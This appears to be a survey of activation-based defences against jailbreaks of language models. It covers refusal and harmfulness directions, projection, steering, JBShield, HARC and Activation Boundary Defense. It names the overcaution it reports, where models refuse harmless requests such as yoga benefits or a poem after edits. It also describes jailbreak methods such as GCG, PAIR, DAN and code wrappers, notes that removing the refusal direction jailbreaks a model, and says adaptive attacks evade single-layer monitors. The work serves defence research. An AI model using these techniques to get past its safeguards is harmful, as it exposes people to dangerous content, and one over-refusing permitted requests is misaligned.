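# Activation-based defences that recover the request hidden in a jailbreak prompt

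## Wrapped prompts, activations and projections

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a large language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. This training works fairly well when the request is made outright, but much less well when it is hidden in a story, a role-play, a fixed template or a string of odd characters. One group of defences works on the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing the prompt. These defences try to recover the hidden request so that the model treats the prompt as it would treat the request alone.

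### A plain request and a wrapped one

*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives "how to rob a bank" as an example of a question that a safety-trained model refuses. Someone could instead ask for a film scene in which an old thief explains to a newcomer how to rob a bank. This request seeks the same information, but a model that refused the bare question may well write the scene, including the method. The bare question is the plain request, the film scene around it is the wrapper, and the two together are a wrapped prompt.

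Many people write fiction with chatbots, so a wrapper is not suspicious in itself. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) includes a prompt that asks for the precise steps a film character takes to stop others from pirating their work, and it adds the usual assurance that everything is purely fictional. This is a wrapped benign prompt, which has a harmless goal but uses the same frame as a jailbreak. A defence that refused every film script would block this prompt as well as the one about the bank robber.

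Six attacks come up repeatedly in experiments on these defences:

- GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient) uses the model's gradients to search for a suffix, usually gibberish, that makes a compliant opening to the answer more likely.
- AutoDAN runs an evolutionary search for wrappers that read as ordinary prose.
- PAIR hands the job to a second language model, which keeps rewriting the prompt in light of the target's replies.
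- TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) also uses an attacker model, but tries several rewrites at each step and drops the unpromising ones.
- DeepInception nests the request in stories within stories.
- DAN ("Do Anything Now") is a family of hand-written prompts from online communities that tell the model to play a character without rules.

*DoubtProbe* (2026) distinguishes attacks that depend on visibly odd structure from attacks that leave the text coherent but change how the model interprets it. Filters that check the surface of the text help only against odd structure. In tests reported in *SAID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a filter that rejects improbable-looking text cut the harmfulness of Vicuna-7B's replies to GCG from 4.80 to 1.00 on a five-point scale. Against AutoDAN, the score was 4.86 with or without the filter.

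### What a model computes for each token

A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a vector, typically several thousand numbers long, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something and adds the result, so the vector is a running total, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions:

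x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ (at the next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the vector for token i. Attn, the attention step, brings in information from that token and the tokens before it. MLP, a small neural network, then processes each token's vector separately. An activation is a token's vector at a given layer.

Each token in a prompt can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector for the third word contains nothing about the fourth. A single vector can hold information from the whole prompt, both wrapper and request, only near the end. The model also computes the first word of its reply from the final vector. Most of the methods therefore read the last token.

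The "last token" of a prompt can mean the last token of the user's message or the last token of the chat template, which adds a few fixed marker tokens after the message. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two positions. Activations at the end of the user's text clustered mainly by whether the request was harmful, whereas those at the end of the template clustered mainly by whether the model refused. Without the closing markers, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 58.9% of harmful instructions instead of 96%, and Qwen2-7B-Instruct refused 81.3% instead of 98%. A method that reads activations a few tokens earlier or later may therefore be measuring something different. The position used also varies by model. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reads Qwen3-8B at the last prompt token and Llama-3.1-8B four tokens before it.

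### A direction as a difference of means

Suppose one wants to find where in these thousands of numbers a model represents harmfulness. The standard recipe is short. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and average the activations at one layer and one token position, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

The vector r points from the typical harmless activation to the typical harmful one. Arditi and colleagues computed it from 128 prompts of each kind, at every layer and every template token after the request. From these candidates they kept the one that best switched refusal on and off in a small validation set without changing much else. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing this single direction led the models to comply with harmful instructions, and adding it led them to refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for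 example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous".

A difference of means captures whatever separates the two sets of prompts, including differences the researcher did not intend, and this weakness affects every method built on it. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in harmfulness, but in a safety-trained model they also differ in whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by appending to harmless instructions a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Shifting the model's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Yes", while shifting them along the refusal direction left it at "No", even though the same shift makes a model refuse when given the instruction alone. The two directions are therefore distinct, although a careless choice of prompts or token position can mix them together.

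Refusal involves more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals and finds geometrically distinct directions that share a large common component. Removing a direction computed from all the sets together suppressed refusals broadly, so a single direction is still a useful approximation.

### Removing, adding and reading

Let h be an activation and v a direction scaled to length one. The dot product h·v, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results, measures how much of h lies along v.

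To remove that component, subtract it:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

For example, if an activation had two numbers instead of several thousand, h could be (2, 1) and v could be (0.6, 0.8). Then h·v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, so the part of h along v is (1.2, 1.6), and subtracting it from h leaves h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The dot product of h′ with v is zero, which confirms that h′ has no part along v. Projecting out v means removing the part of h along v and leaving the part at right angles to v unchanged. If the length of v were not one, the formula would subtract the wrong amount.

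The simplest form of steering instead adds the direction, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. With α = 3, the same activation becomes (3.8, 3.4). Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, unlike removal, which always sets the component along v to zero.

Detection does not change the model's computation. It computes h·v, here 2, or the cosine of the angle between h and v, here about 0.89, and compares the value with a threshold. The system can then block the prompt or let the model process it as usual.

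All three operations can be used for attack or defence. For example, projecting out the refusal direction jailbreaks a model, while projecting out a direction that wrappers contribute is a defence. How much of the network to edit is a separate choice. Arditi and colleagues added their vector at only one layer, but removed it at every layer and every token so that no later layer could reintroduce it.

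Removal sets an activation's component along v to zero, but for ordinary prompts that component may not be zero. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the edited activation is not guaranteed to be meaningful, and reports that one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after such an edit. A defence can thus appear to block an attack by breaking the model, which is one reason to check the content of the output.

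### Recovering the request in words

A more direct way to recover the request in a wrapped prompt is to have the model write it out. Three methods do this, and they are a natural comparison for the activation-based ones.

Intention Analysis, from Zhang and colleagues, has the model state the prompt's essential intention and then, in a second turn, answer in line with its safety policy. On Vicuna-7B, the average attack success rate (the share of attack prompts that obtain a harmful answer) fell from 79.0% to 2.85% over five attacks, while the time per prompt rose from 10.2 to 17.3 seconds. When the researchers replaced every stated intention with a blank or with random tokens, the success rate on DAN prompts still stayed below 10%. A good part of the protection therefore seems to come from the fixed format or the reminder about policy, rather than from recovering the request.

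The instruction to state an intention is also only text in the prompt, so other text can override it. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) shows a one-turn version of Intention Analysis failing on a role-play prompt that begins by cancelling all earlier instructions.

*Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2025) describes Intent-FT, which fine-tunes a model to state the intention behind a prompt before answering it. The training data contains 100 wrapped harmful prompts and, in the standard mix, five times as many benign ones. A teacher model, given the plain request, wrote the intention for each harmful prompt. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the PAIR attack succeeded 89% of the time against Intention Analysis and 22% of the time against Intent-FT.

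SAID, from Chen and colleagues, has the model reduce the prompt to one or more short intentions, puts a brief opener such as "Can I" in front of each, and rejects the whole prompt if the model refuses any of them. On Llama-2-7B, SAID and Intention Analysis both brought harmfulness close to the lowest possible score. But answers to benign prompts scored 2.41 out of 5 under Intention Analysis, compared with 4.00 under SAID and 4.06 with no defence. Intention Analysis also took 2.31 times as long per generated token as the undefended model, while SAID took 1.04 times as long. Zhang and colleagues had found no such loss of quality under Intention Analysis on the same model with a different benchmark (a win rate of 57.6%, against 57.5% undefended), so the measured loss depends a good deal on who measures it and how.

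Intention Analysis and SAID need only the ability to send text to a model, so a customer of a commercial service could run either. Intent-FT needs the weights or a fine-tuning service; Yeo and colleagues used OpenAI's for GPT-4.1-mini. The activation-based methods need access to the model's internals while it runs, so in practice only whoever hosts the model can use them. But a projection takes only a dot product and a subtraction at each edited vector, which is far less computation than generating even one extra sentence. An instruction inside a wrapper also cannot cancel the subtraction, though an attacker can still look for text whose activations avoid the direction being removed. Unlike a projection, the text-based methods produce a sentence that a person can read and check.

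### How experiments score a defence

Attack success rate depends on the judge. For most of their attacks, Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as safe if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Chen and colleagues object that a model can open with a refusal and then supply the harmful content anyway. Yeo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade each answer from 1 to 10 and counted only a 10 as a success, which is a strict threshold. With Intention Analysis on Llama-3.1-8B, PAIR succeeded 32% of the time by this count, but the mean grade over all answers was 7.0, so the attacks counted as failures still averaged around 5.6. Success rates from papers with different judges should not be compared without a warning.

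Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. The usual test, XSTest, consists of innocent questions that contain alarming words, such as "How can I smash my exam next week". On 250 of its prompts, Intent-FT lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini below that of the undefended models, while Intention Analysis tended to raise it. XSTest leaves a large gap because its questions are plain and unwrapped, so a defence could pass it easily and still refuse a harmless request for a film script about piracy.

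An adaptive attack is designed or optimised against the defended model. Much of the published evidence does not come from such attacks. Zhang and colleagues optimised their GCG suffixes on undefended Vicuna models and then reused them, so their near-zero success rates are weak evidence of how Intention Analysis would fare against an attacker who planned for it from the start. The label can also mislead, because "Adaptive Attack" in Yeo and colleagues' results is the name of a particular published method. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) finds that activation-based detectors that monitor a single layer, or compare activations with one fixed refusal vector, are brittle once the attacker takes them into account, because the attack can shift the signal into parts of the network that the detector does not monitor.

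## What a wrapper does to the representation of a harmful request

A model can answer a wrapped request only if it has worked out what the request asks, so its activations must contain some trace of the request. For a defence to use this trace, it must appear before the model commits to an answer, and a simple operation, such as a dot product or a subtraction, must be able to extract it. Several groups have looked for such a trace by comparing activations on plain and wrapped harmful requests, and their results only partly agree.

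### A shift that different wrappers share

The simplest account of a wrapper is that it adds roughly the same vector w to whatever request it surrounds:

activation(wrapped) ≈ activation(plain) + w

If this is right, subtracting w gives back something close to the plain request. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) estimated w separately for each type of jailbreak. They took the difference between the activations of each harmful request and its wrapped version, at a middle layer and the last token of the instruction, and averaged it over 282 pairs. The data covered 352 harmful requests and 26 jailbreak types, including personas, poems and GCG suffixes. They tested seven chat models, of which four were easy to jailbreak (two sizes of Vicuna, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B) and three were more strongly aligned Llama models.

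In the four susceptible models, these jailbreak vectors pointed in similar directions, with mean cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66. They were much less similar to two control vectors, one from translating requests into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models, and one representing happiness. The similarity among the jailbreak vectors is therefore not just something all activation vectors share.

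Ball and colleagues then took jailbreak prompts that had succeeded and subtracted the vectors at every token. A vector computed from one type of jailbreak usually stopped the other types too. The GCG vector, which came from gibberish suffixes, reduced the success rate to zero in all three of the susceptible models where they could build it. The table shows the share of previously successful jailbreaks that still worked after each kind of subtraction.

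| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Same vectors, harmfulness projected out | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0% | 58.3% | 80.3% |

The middle column reports a test of what the shared shift consists of. Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites of them, and found that the jailbreak vectors pointed partly against it in every susceptible model except MPT 7B. Projecting this direction out hardly changed how similar the vectors were to one another, but it made them much less effective at stopping jailbreaks in every model except MPT 7B. This suggests that the harmfulness component accounts for much of the vectors' ability to stop jailbreaks, even though most of their geometric similarity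 comes from other components.

They also measured how far activations at the end of the instruction lay along the harmfulness direction. Successful jailbreaks scored lower than plain requests, though the drop was small in MPT 7B. The size of the drop did not predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. Poems caused one of the largest drops but worked on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. A persona called "evil confidant" caused a comparatively small drop in Qwen1.5 14B but worked on about 96% of requests.

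A refusal after the subtraction does not necessarily show that the model has recovered the request. A jailbreak vector points partly away from harmfulness, so subtracting it adds harmfulness to the representation, and Ball and colleagues showed that adding harmfulness makes models refuse harmless questions. The subtraction may therefore push the model toward refusing anything. Testing benign prompts in jailbreak wrappers would distinguish these explanations, but Ball and colleagues checked ordinary ability with MMLU, a set of plain multiple-choice questions. Accuracy fell by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna and MPT models, by up to 5 in the Llama models and by 16 in Qwen1.5 14B. Of the four susceptible models, Qwen also had its jailbreaks eliminated most completely.

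### Leaving the region of refused prompts

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) describe a wrapper as moving a request's representation out of a region rather than along a direction. They argue that earlier studies disagreed about where in the network jailbreaks act because those studies used only about 100 prompts of each kind. They analysed 32,507 prompts on one model, Vicuna-7B v1.3: 20,000 benign prompts, 8,556 plain harmful requests and 3,951 prompts from seven jailbreak methods. Nearly half of the jailbreak prompts came from AdvPrompter and only 110 came from PAIR, so the sample is much smaller for some wrappers than for plain prompts.

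Gao and colleagues compressed the last-token activations to two dimensions with a method that tries to preserve the distances between points. Harmful prompts that the model refused formed a cluster. Successful jailbreaks lay mostly outside it, and this shift was already visible in the lowest layers. To measure the shift, they drew a ball around the centre of the harmful activations, large enough to hold 80% of them. Fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations fell inside.

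They call the edge of the cluster the safety boundary. To estimate how far away it lies, they pushed the activations of refused prompts in random directions:

a ← a + r·û

Here a is the activation, û is a random unit vector and r is the distance the activation is moved along it. At r = 0, the model refused more than 99% of the prompts. Refusals fell as r grew, most steeply between 10 and 20 in the first layer and at larger distances in deeper layers. On this account, a wrapper may only need to move the activation away from those of the prompts on which the model learned to refuse, even if the request still looks harmful.

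Gao and colleagues recognised refusals by stock phrases, as Zhang and colleagues mostly did, so an answer garbled by a large push would count as a success for the attacker. The boundary also looks irregular, since in one example the model complied at r = 30, declined at r = 80 and complied again at r = 100. Overlap in a two-dimensional picture cannot establish the researchers' conclusion that no straight boundary separates harmful from benign prompts in most layers, because the activations have 4,096 dimensions.

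### Pulling outlying activations back

Activation Boundary Defense (ABD), from the same paper, tries to return activations to the region of refused prompts. At a chosen layer it replaces a coordinate x of the activation, one of its 4,096 numbers, with

x′ = α·tanh(β(x − μ)) + μ

where μ is the average coordinate value at that layer, computed from 400 harmful prompts. The function tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out toward 1 and −1, so x′ can never lie more than α away from μ. With μ = 0, α = 2 and β = 0.5, for example, a value of 0.2 stays at about 0.2, a value of 1 becomes 0.92, and a value of 6 becomes 1.99. Near the mean, the formula multiplies the deviation by αβ, so it leaves ordinary values alone only if that product is close to 1.

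An automated search chooses the layers, the values of α and β, and the fraction of coordinates to change. It maximises

J = 0.8 × (share of attacks refused) + 0.2 × (1 − share of layers changed)

on harmful prompts with a GCG suffix. The search picked layers 5 and 12 in Vicuna-7B and layers 2 and 12 in Llama-2-7B, which Gao and colleagues take as confirmation that the low and middle layers matter most. But they had started the search with layers 2 and 12 switched on, so the Llama-2 result adds little.

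The formula trims unusually large values in any direction, without using a harmfulness direction or comparing the activations with those of the plain request. After ABD, all the jailbreak activations fell inside the ball around the harmful prompts. This is weak evidence that ABD recovered the hidden request, because trimming shrinks almost any activation, including benign ones.

Gao and colleagues report that ABD leads models to refuse over 98% of attacks on average. Their detailed results support a similar figure for suffix attacks, but not for wrappers that read as ordinary prose. On 50 harmful requests with Vicuna-7B, ABD raised refusals from 4% to 100% against GCG, a suffix attack, but from 30% to 76% against PAIR, from 10% to 58% against DeepInception, and from 6% to only 44% against AutoDAN. On the full set of about 520 requests, Vicuna-7B with ABD refused just 21% of AutoDAN prompts.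 ABD did better on Llama-2-7B, with refusals of 92% against PAIR and 100% against the other three, though that model already refused at least half of the prompts from each attack without ABD.

This pattern makes sense if gibberish produces outlying values and fluent text mostly does not. The tuning on GCG suffixes probably contributed too. In the same tests, Intention Analysis, which has the model state the purpose of a prompt first, reached 100% against all four attacks on both models. ABD did better on ordinary prompts. Vicuna-7B took 2.30 seconds per query with ABD, compared with 2.29 undefended and 4.28 with Intention Analysis. The quality of its answers stayed at about 3.3 out of 5 with ABD but fell to 2.7 with Intention Analysis.

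### Harmfulness that reappears in later layers

An earlier study, *JailbreakLens* (2024), found that the answer depends on the layer. He, Xu and colleagues trained probes (small classifiers that read activations) to tell harmful prompts from harmless rewrites of them, and applied the probes at every layer to seven kinds of jailbreak in five Llama and Vicuna models. In Llama-2-7B the probes reached about 99% accuracy from roughly the tenth layer on. This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that harmful and benign prompts are not separable, although the study used only 400 sampled prompts.

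In about the first ten layers, the probes labelled most jailbreaks safe, but this result deserves little weight because the probes were not yet reliable at that depth. By the end of the network, they labelled AutoDAN and PAIR prompts harmful. They labelled three other attacks safe throughout: DeepInception, ReNeLLM (which rewrites the request and places it in a task such as filling in a table) and CodeChameleon (which turns it into a code-completion problem). A defence that uses this kind of probe in the late layers would therefore have a usable signal for AutoDAN and PAIR, but not for the other three attacks.

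He and colleagues also converted intermediate activations into words, using the matrix that normally turns the model's final activation into next-token scores. Their example PAIR prompt produced refusal words from the middle layers onward, while their DeepInception example produced words such as "Here" and "Sure". The harmful end of two of their three probe directions decoded into "cannot" and "Sorry", which suggests the probes partly measured whether the model was about to refuse.

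### Separate readings of harmfulness and refusal

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows Zhao and colleagues in measuring harmfulness at the end of the user's text and refusal at the end of the chat template. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely aligned around layer 12 but diverge in layers 20 to 28, so the main readings come from layer 27. Chua and colleagues took these readings on successful prompts from DAN, PAIR and CodeAttack, which presents the request as code to complete.

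They also built two directions for the answer, averaging activations over its first 32 tokens:

harmfulness in the answer = mean(harmful answers) − mean(harmless answers)

refusal in the answer = mean(refusals) − mean(harmful answers)

The researchers projected out the model's refusal direction to get harmful answers that it would normally refuse to give. On Llama-3.1-8B, each of the three attacks gave a different pattern.

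| Attack | Harmfulness at the prompt | Refusal at the prompt | Readings during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | intact | suppressed | strong on both |
| PAIR | negative | active | strong on both |
| CodeAttack | close to benign | close to benign | moderate to weak |

The negative reading for PAIR means the model represents its prompts as less harmful than ordinary benign ones. Chua and colleagues attribute this to PAIR paraphrasing requests until they resemble educational or safety-minded questions.

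The DAN result seems to contradict Ball and colleagues, who found lower harmfulness for every type of successful jailbreak, including personas. The two studies used different models, but they also read different layers. Ball and colleagues read the middle of the network. If harmfulness and refusal are as closely aligned there as they are around layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, a drop in refusal would also lower measured harmfulness. The PAIR result is also compatible with He and colleagues, since a probe that partly measures refusal would label PAIR prompts harmful. JBShield, another defence, is based on a finding closer to the DAN result, that models still represent the content of wrapped prompts as harmful.

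The patterns are less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B. CodeAttack again overlaps with benign prompts, but Chua and colleagues describe both DAN and PAIR as having moderate to high readings on the two directions. This is hard to reconcile with their report, in the same paper, that PAIR makes the harmfulness reading negative in both models. The CodeAttack finding is therefore better supported than the negative reading for PAIR, which relies mainly on the Llama results.

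### What a correction at the prompt could repair

DAN is the easiest case for a defence because the harmfulness reading still marks the request as harmful, even though the model doesn't refuse it. A defence could use this reading to decide when to restore the refusal component or remove whatever the wrapper adds to counter it. A harmless question inside the same persona should have a low harmfulness reading, so the defence could leave it alone.

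PAIR prompts are harder to defend against. A defence triggered by harmfulness would classify them as safer than average and let them through. Projecting out the harmfulness direction would not restore the signal, because projection sets their negative component to zero, whereas a plain harmful request has a positive one. There is also no fixed wrapper to subtract, because PAIR rewrites the request itself. The refusal direction is still active and could serve as the trigger instead. But the model complied despite that activation, so the refusal direction evidently does not capture everything that determines whether the model refuses.

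With CodeAttack, a prompt-stage correction has little to amplify in either reading, and adding harmfulness regardless would affect ordinary programming questions just as much. The request may still have left a trace, since the two directions come from plain prompts and cover only two of several thousand dimensions. Chua and colleagues suggest including obfuscated prompts when computing the directions. Alternatively, the model may piece the request together only as it completes the code, in which case no operation on the last prompt token would find it.

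HARC itself is a fine-tuning method, and its results offer a partial test of this reasoning. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosines between a prompt's activations and the two directions. For harmful prompts, training minimises

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref), with m = 0.5

This loss reaches zero only when both readings are at least 0.5. Other loss terms apply the same idea to the answer, train the model to write refusals, and keep its behaviour on benign prompts close to the original. After training, the representations of DAN and PAIR prompts moved into the region of plain harmful requests, while those of CodeAttack prompts stayed among the benign ones.

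Chua and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5 and rescaled the average to 0–1, so their "attack success rate" is not the share of prompts that succeeded. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score for PAIR fell from 0.47 to 0.06, but the score for CodeAttack fell only from 0.35 to 0.29. They did not score DAN, where a repair should be easiest. Training with the prompt-stage loss but not the answer-stage loss lowered the PAIR score to 0.08, so training can repair PAIR at the prompt even if a fixed subtraction cannot. However, part of the gain came from ordinary refusal training, which lowered the score to 0.18 without either loss.

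### When the signal returns only during the answer

The harmfulness reading for PAIR prompts recovers once the model starts to answer, plausibly because the answer states the harmful content in the model's own words, without the wrapper. This would also explain why the reading recovers less for CodeAttack, if the model's answers there are still partly code.

A defence that reads only the last prompt token will miss this signal. It has to keep reading while the model writes, and then stop or steer the answer, because the model kept writing its DAN and PAIR answers even while refusal was strongly active. If the defence averages over 32 tokens, as the HARC measurements do, the service must also hold back the start of each answer until the check is complete. A defence that works this way is judging the answer rather than recovering the request, and a classifier that reads the output text could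 do the same job.

The published measurements probably overstate how well such a monitor would work. Chua and colleagues plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which a monitor would not know in advance. Checking only the first few tokens would not be safe either. In one AutoDAN example from He and colleagues, Llama-2-7B opened with a refusal and a strong refusal signal, then lost the signal and gave the harmful instructions.

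It is also unclear whether training on the answer catches attacks that training on the prompt misses. For CodeAttack on Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness score was 0.22 with only the answer-stage loss and 0.27 with only the prompt-stage loss. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the answer-stage loss did worse, scoring 0.33 compared with 0.27. Using both losses gave 0.29 on Llama and 0.34 on Qwen, worse than the prompt-stage loss alone on both models. The combination did reduce over-refusal. Qwen refused 2.6% of harmless XSTest questions with both losses, compared with 5.7% with the prompt-stage loss alone. The harmfulness scores all come from existing attacks. Chua and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about HARC, and they leave open how to handle an attack that keeps the readings low during both the prompt and the answer.

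## How JBShield weakens the jailbreak direction

If different wrappers shift activations in a similar way, a defence could compute the shift once and subtract it from every prompt. Bergman tried this on a small chat model, Gemma 2 2B, in *Avoiding jailbreaks by discouraging their representation in activation space*. The work was a four-week project for a 2024 BlueDot Impact course on AI alignment.

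### A jailbreak feature in a small model

Each attack in the experiment was a two-turn conversation. The user sent a jailbreak prompt from an online community, the model replied, and the user then asked "How can I hack into someone's email account?" For comparison, Bergman put the same question to the model with nothing before it, and the model refused. The "jailbreak feature" was the difference between the two cases at layer 14 and the last token before the answer, with 256 successful attacks on the first side:

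r = mean(answered) − mean(refused)

Bergman tested two edits, subtracting r from the activations and projecting it out at every layer. The test set contained 156 other conversations in which the attack had worked and 100 in which it had failed. Bergman used two language models that classify harmful text, Llama Guard 2 and HarmBench's classifier, to judge the answers.

| Edit | Attack success (Llama Guard 2) | Attack success (HarmBench) | Harmless prompts refused |
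|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.6% | 59.4% | 3.2% |
| Subtract r | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.9% |
| Project out r | 96.9% | 84.8% | 18.9% |

Subtracting r stopped every attack, including those from 18 communities whose prompts weren't used to compute r. But the experiment used only one harmful question, so it can't show that subtracting r would stop attacks with other questions. The refused examples in the comparison were in effect a single short prompt, so r also reflects conversation length and the presence of an earlier turn.

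Even in this narrow test, the edits caused serious over-refusal. The model declined to write a rhyming poem because it supposedly lacked the ability, and called a list of San Francisco tech companies unethical and potentially illegal. Bergman suggests subtracting a smaller multiple of r, which might reduce the problem, but did not test this.

Bergman could not explain why projection made the attacks more successful. One likely reason is that r points from refusal toward compliance, so it contains part of the refusal direction with its sign reversed. Subtracting r pushes the model toward refusal, but projecting it out removes part of the refusal component, similar to how Arditi and colleagues jailbroke models. This does not explain the extra refusals of harmless prompts, some of which may result from damage to the model.

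### Two directions from pairs of prompts

A defence could avoid much of this over-refusal by editing the activations only when it detects a jailbreak. *JBShield*, by Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025), takes this approach. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who devised Intention Analysis.) Detection and editing both use two directions. The toxic direction, their name for a harmfulness direction, separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the jailbreak direction separates harmful prompts wrapped in a jailbreak from plain harmful ones.

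To compute the toxic direction, Zhang and colleagues pair 30 harmful prompts at random with 30 harmless ones. They take the activation e of each prompt's last token and put the differences into a matrix, one pair to a row. The jailbreak direction comes from a second matrix of the same kind:

row i of D_toxic = e(harmfulᵢ) − e(harmlessᵢ)

row i of D_jailbreak = e(wrappedᵢ) − e(plain harmfulᵢ)

They then extract the main direction of each matrix with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard way of breaking a matrix into components. The first component gives the vector v of length one that maximises

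(row₁·v)² + (row₂·v)² + … + (row_N·v)²

The direction SVD returns can differ from the difference of means. Suppose there are only two rows, (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their mean is (1, 0), because the second entries cancel. But the sum of squares is 2 along (1, 0) and 18 along (0, 1), so SVD returns (0, 1), the direction in which the two pairs differ. SVD finds the intended contrast only when that contrast is larger than the other differences between the paired prompts. Random pairing adds differences in topic and length, and usually pairs a wrapped prompt with a plain one that contains a different request. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that closely matched pairs would be better, but argue from their detection results that random ones are good enough.

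The JBShield researchers converted each direction into words to see what it represented, as He and colleagues did with activations. In Mistral-7B, the toxic direction gave "caution" and "warning". The jailbreak direction gave "yes" and "sure" for PAIR, "character" and "persona" for AutoDAN, and "decode" for requests in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits.

Zhang and colleagues also computed a toxic direction by subtracting the activations of harmless prompts from those of wrapped harmful prompts. For GCG and PAIR, this direction again gave words such as "caution" and "warning" in Mistral-7B. They conclude that models still detect the harmful content of a wrapped prompt, and that the wrapper adds a second signal that overrides it. This fits the DAN result in the previous section, where DAN suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness reading intact.

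The conclusion is less certain for other attacks. Puzzler prompts, which give the model clues to a request instead of stating it, produced fragments such as "bekan" and "pdata". Base64 prompts produced "decode" and "base", along with one word that hints at refusal, "unfortunately". In Llama-2-7B, even the plain harmful prompts produced "Sorry" and "cannot", which suggests the toxic direction there partly measures whether the model is about to refuse. As with He and colleagues' probes, this would help reconcile the PAIR result with the negative harmfulness reading that Chua and colleagues found.

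The jailbreak direction doesn't always represent a push toward compliance. One of the attacks translates the request into Zulu, and in Vicuna-13B the words associated with its jailbreak direction included "Johannes", "Ubuntu", "South" and "Cape". This direction seems to represent the language or its region, and a harmless question in Zulu would share that feature.

### The test for a jailbreak

JBShield uses one layer for each direction. For the toxic direction, Zhang and colleagues compute the average similarity between paired harmful and harmless prompts at every layer l,

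S(l) = mean of cos(e(harmfulᵢ), e(harmlessᵢ))

and choose the layer where S is lowest, since the two kinds of prompt differ most there. They choose the layer for the jailbreak direction in the same way, from wrapped and plain harmful prompts. The measure counts any difference between the two sets, so a layer that responds strongly to the length or format of a wrapper could also win.

At those layers, a new prompt x gets two scores:

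s_toxic = cos(e(x) − mean(harmless), v_toxic)

s_jailbreak = cos(e(x) − mean(plain harmful), v_jailbreak)

The first score is high if x differs from ordinary harmless prompts in the way harmful prompts do. The second is high if x differs from plain harmful requests in the way wrapped ones do. Each score has its own threshold, set on the calibration prompts to maximise the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. JBShield treats x as a jailbreak only if both scores reach their thresholds.

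The jailbreak threshold is meant to exclude plain harmful requests, which should have a high toxic score but a low jailbreak score. JBShield can leave these to the model's own safety training. The toxic threshold is meant to exclude harmless requests in a role-play, which should have a low toxic score and a high jailbreak score. Ball and colleagues found that jailbreak vectors tend to point towards the less harmful side of the average harmful prompt. Harmless prompts lie on that side, so even one without a role-play or other wrapper might pass the jailbreak threshold, and the toxic threshold should then prevent a false alarm.

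### Strengthening one direction and weakening the other

When a prompt passes both thresholds, JBShield changes the activations H of all its tokens at the two chosen layers:

H ← H + δ_toxic · v_toxic

H ← H − δ_jailbreak · v_jailbreak

The strengths come from the calibration prompts:

δ_toxic = mean(e(harmful)·v_toxic) − mean(e(harmless)·v_toxic)

δ_jailbreak = mean(e(wrapped)·v_jailbreak) − mean(e(plain harmful)·v_jailbreak)

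Suppose wrapped prompts average 6 along the jailbreak direction and plain harmful ones average 1. Then δ_jailbreak is 5, and subtracting it moves a typical wrapped prompt from 6 to 1. Along this one direction, the correction restores the value of a plain request.

The toxic step amplifies the harmfulness signal beyond its normal level, because JBShield adds δ_toxic only to prompts that already have a high toxic score. If harmful prompts average 5 along the toxic direction and harmless ones average 2, δ_toxic is 3. A wrapped prompt with a value of 4.5 would then move to 7.5, well beyond a typical plain harmful request. This makes the detector's accuracy more important, since the correction makes a harmless prompt look harmful if the detector flags it by mistake.

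After the correction, the model writes its own reply, so it can refuse in terms specific to the request instead of returning a fixed message. The correction strengths stay constant, although the activations change as the model writes. For future work, Zhang and colleagues suggest adjusting the strengths during the reply.

### Detection and attack success

Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield on five chat models against nine attacks. These were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, Puzzler, Zulu, Base64, jailbreak prompts collected from social media, SAA (a hand-written template with a suffix found by random search) and DrAttack (which splits a request into parts and has the model reassemble it). For each attack, they calibrated JBShield on 30 examples of that attack, 30 plain harmful prompts and 30 harmless prompts.

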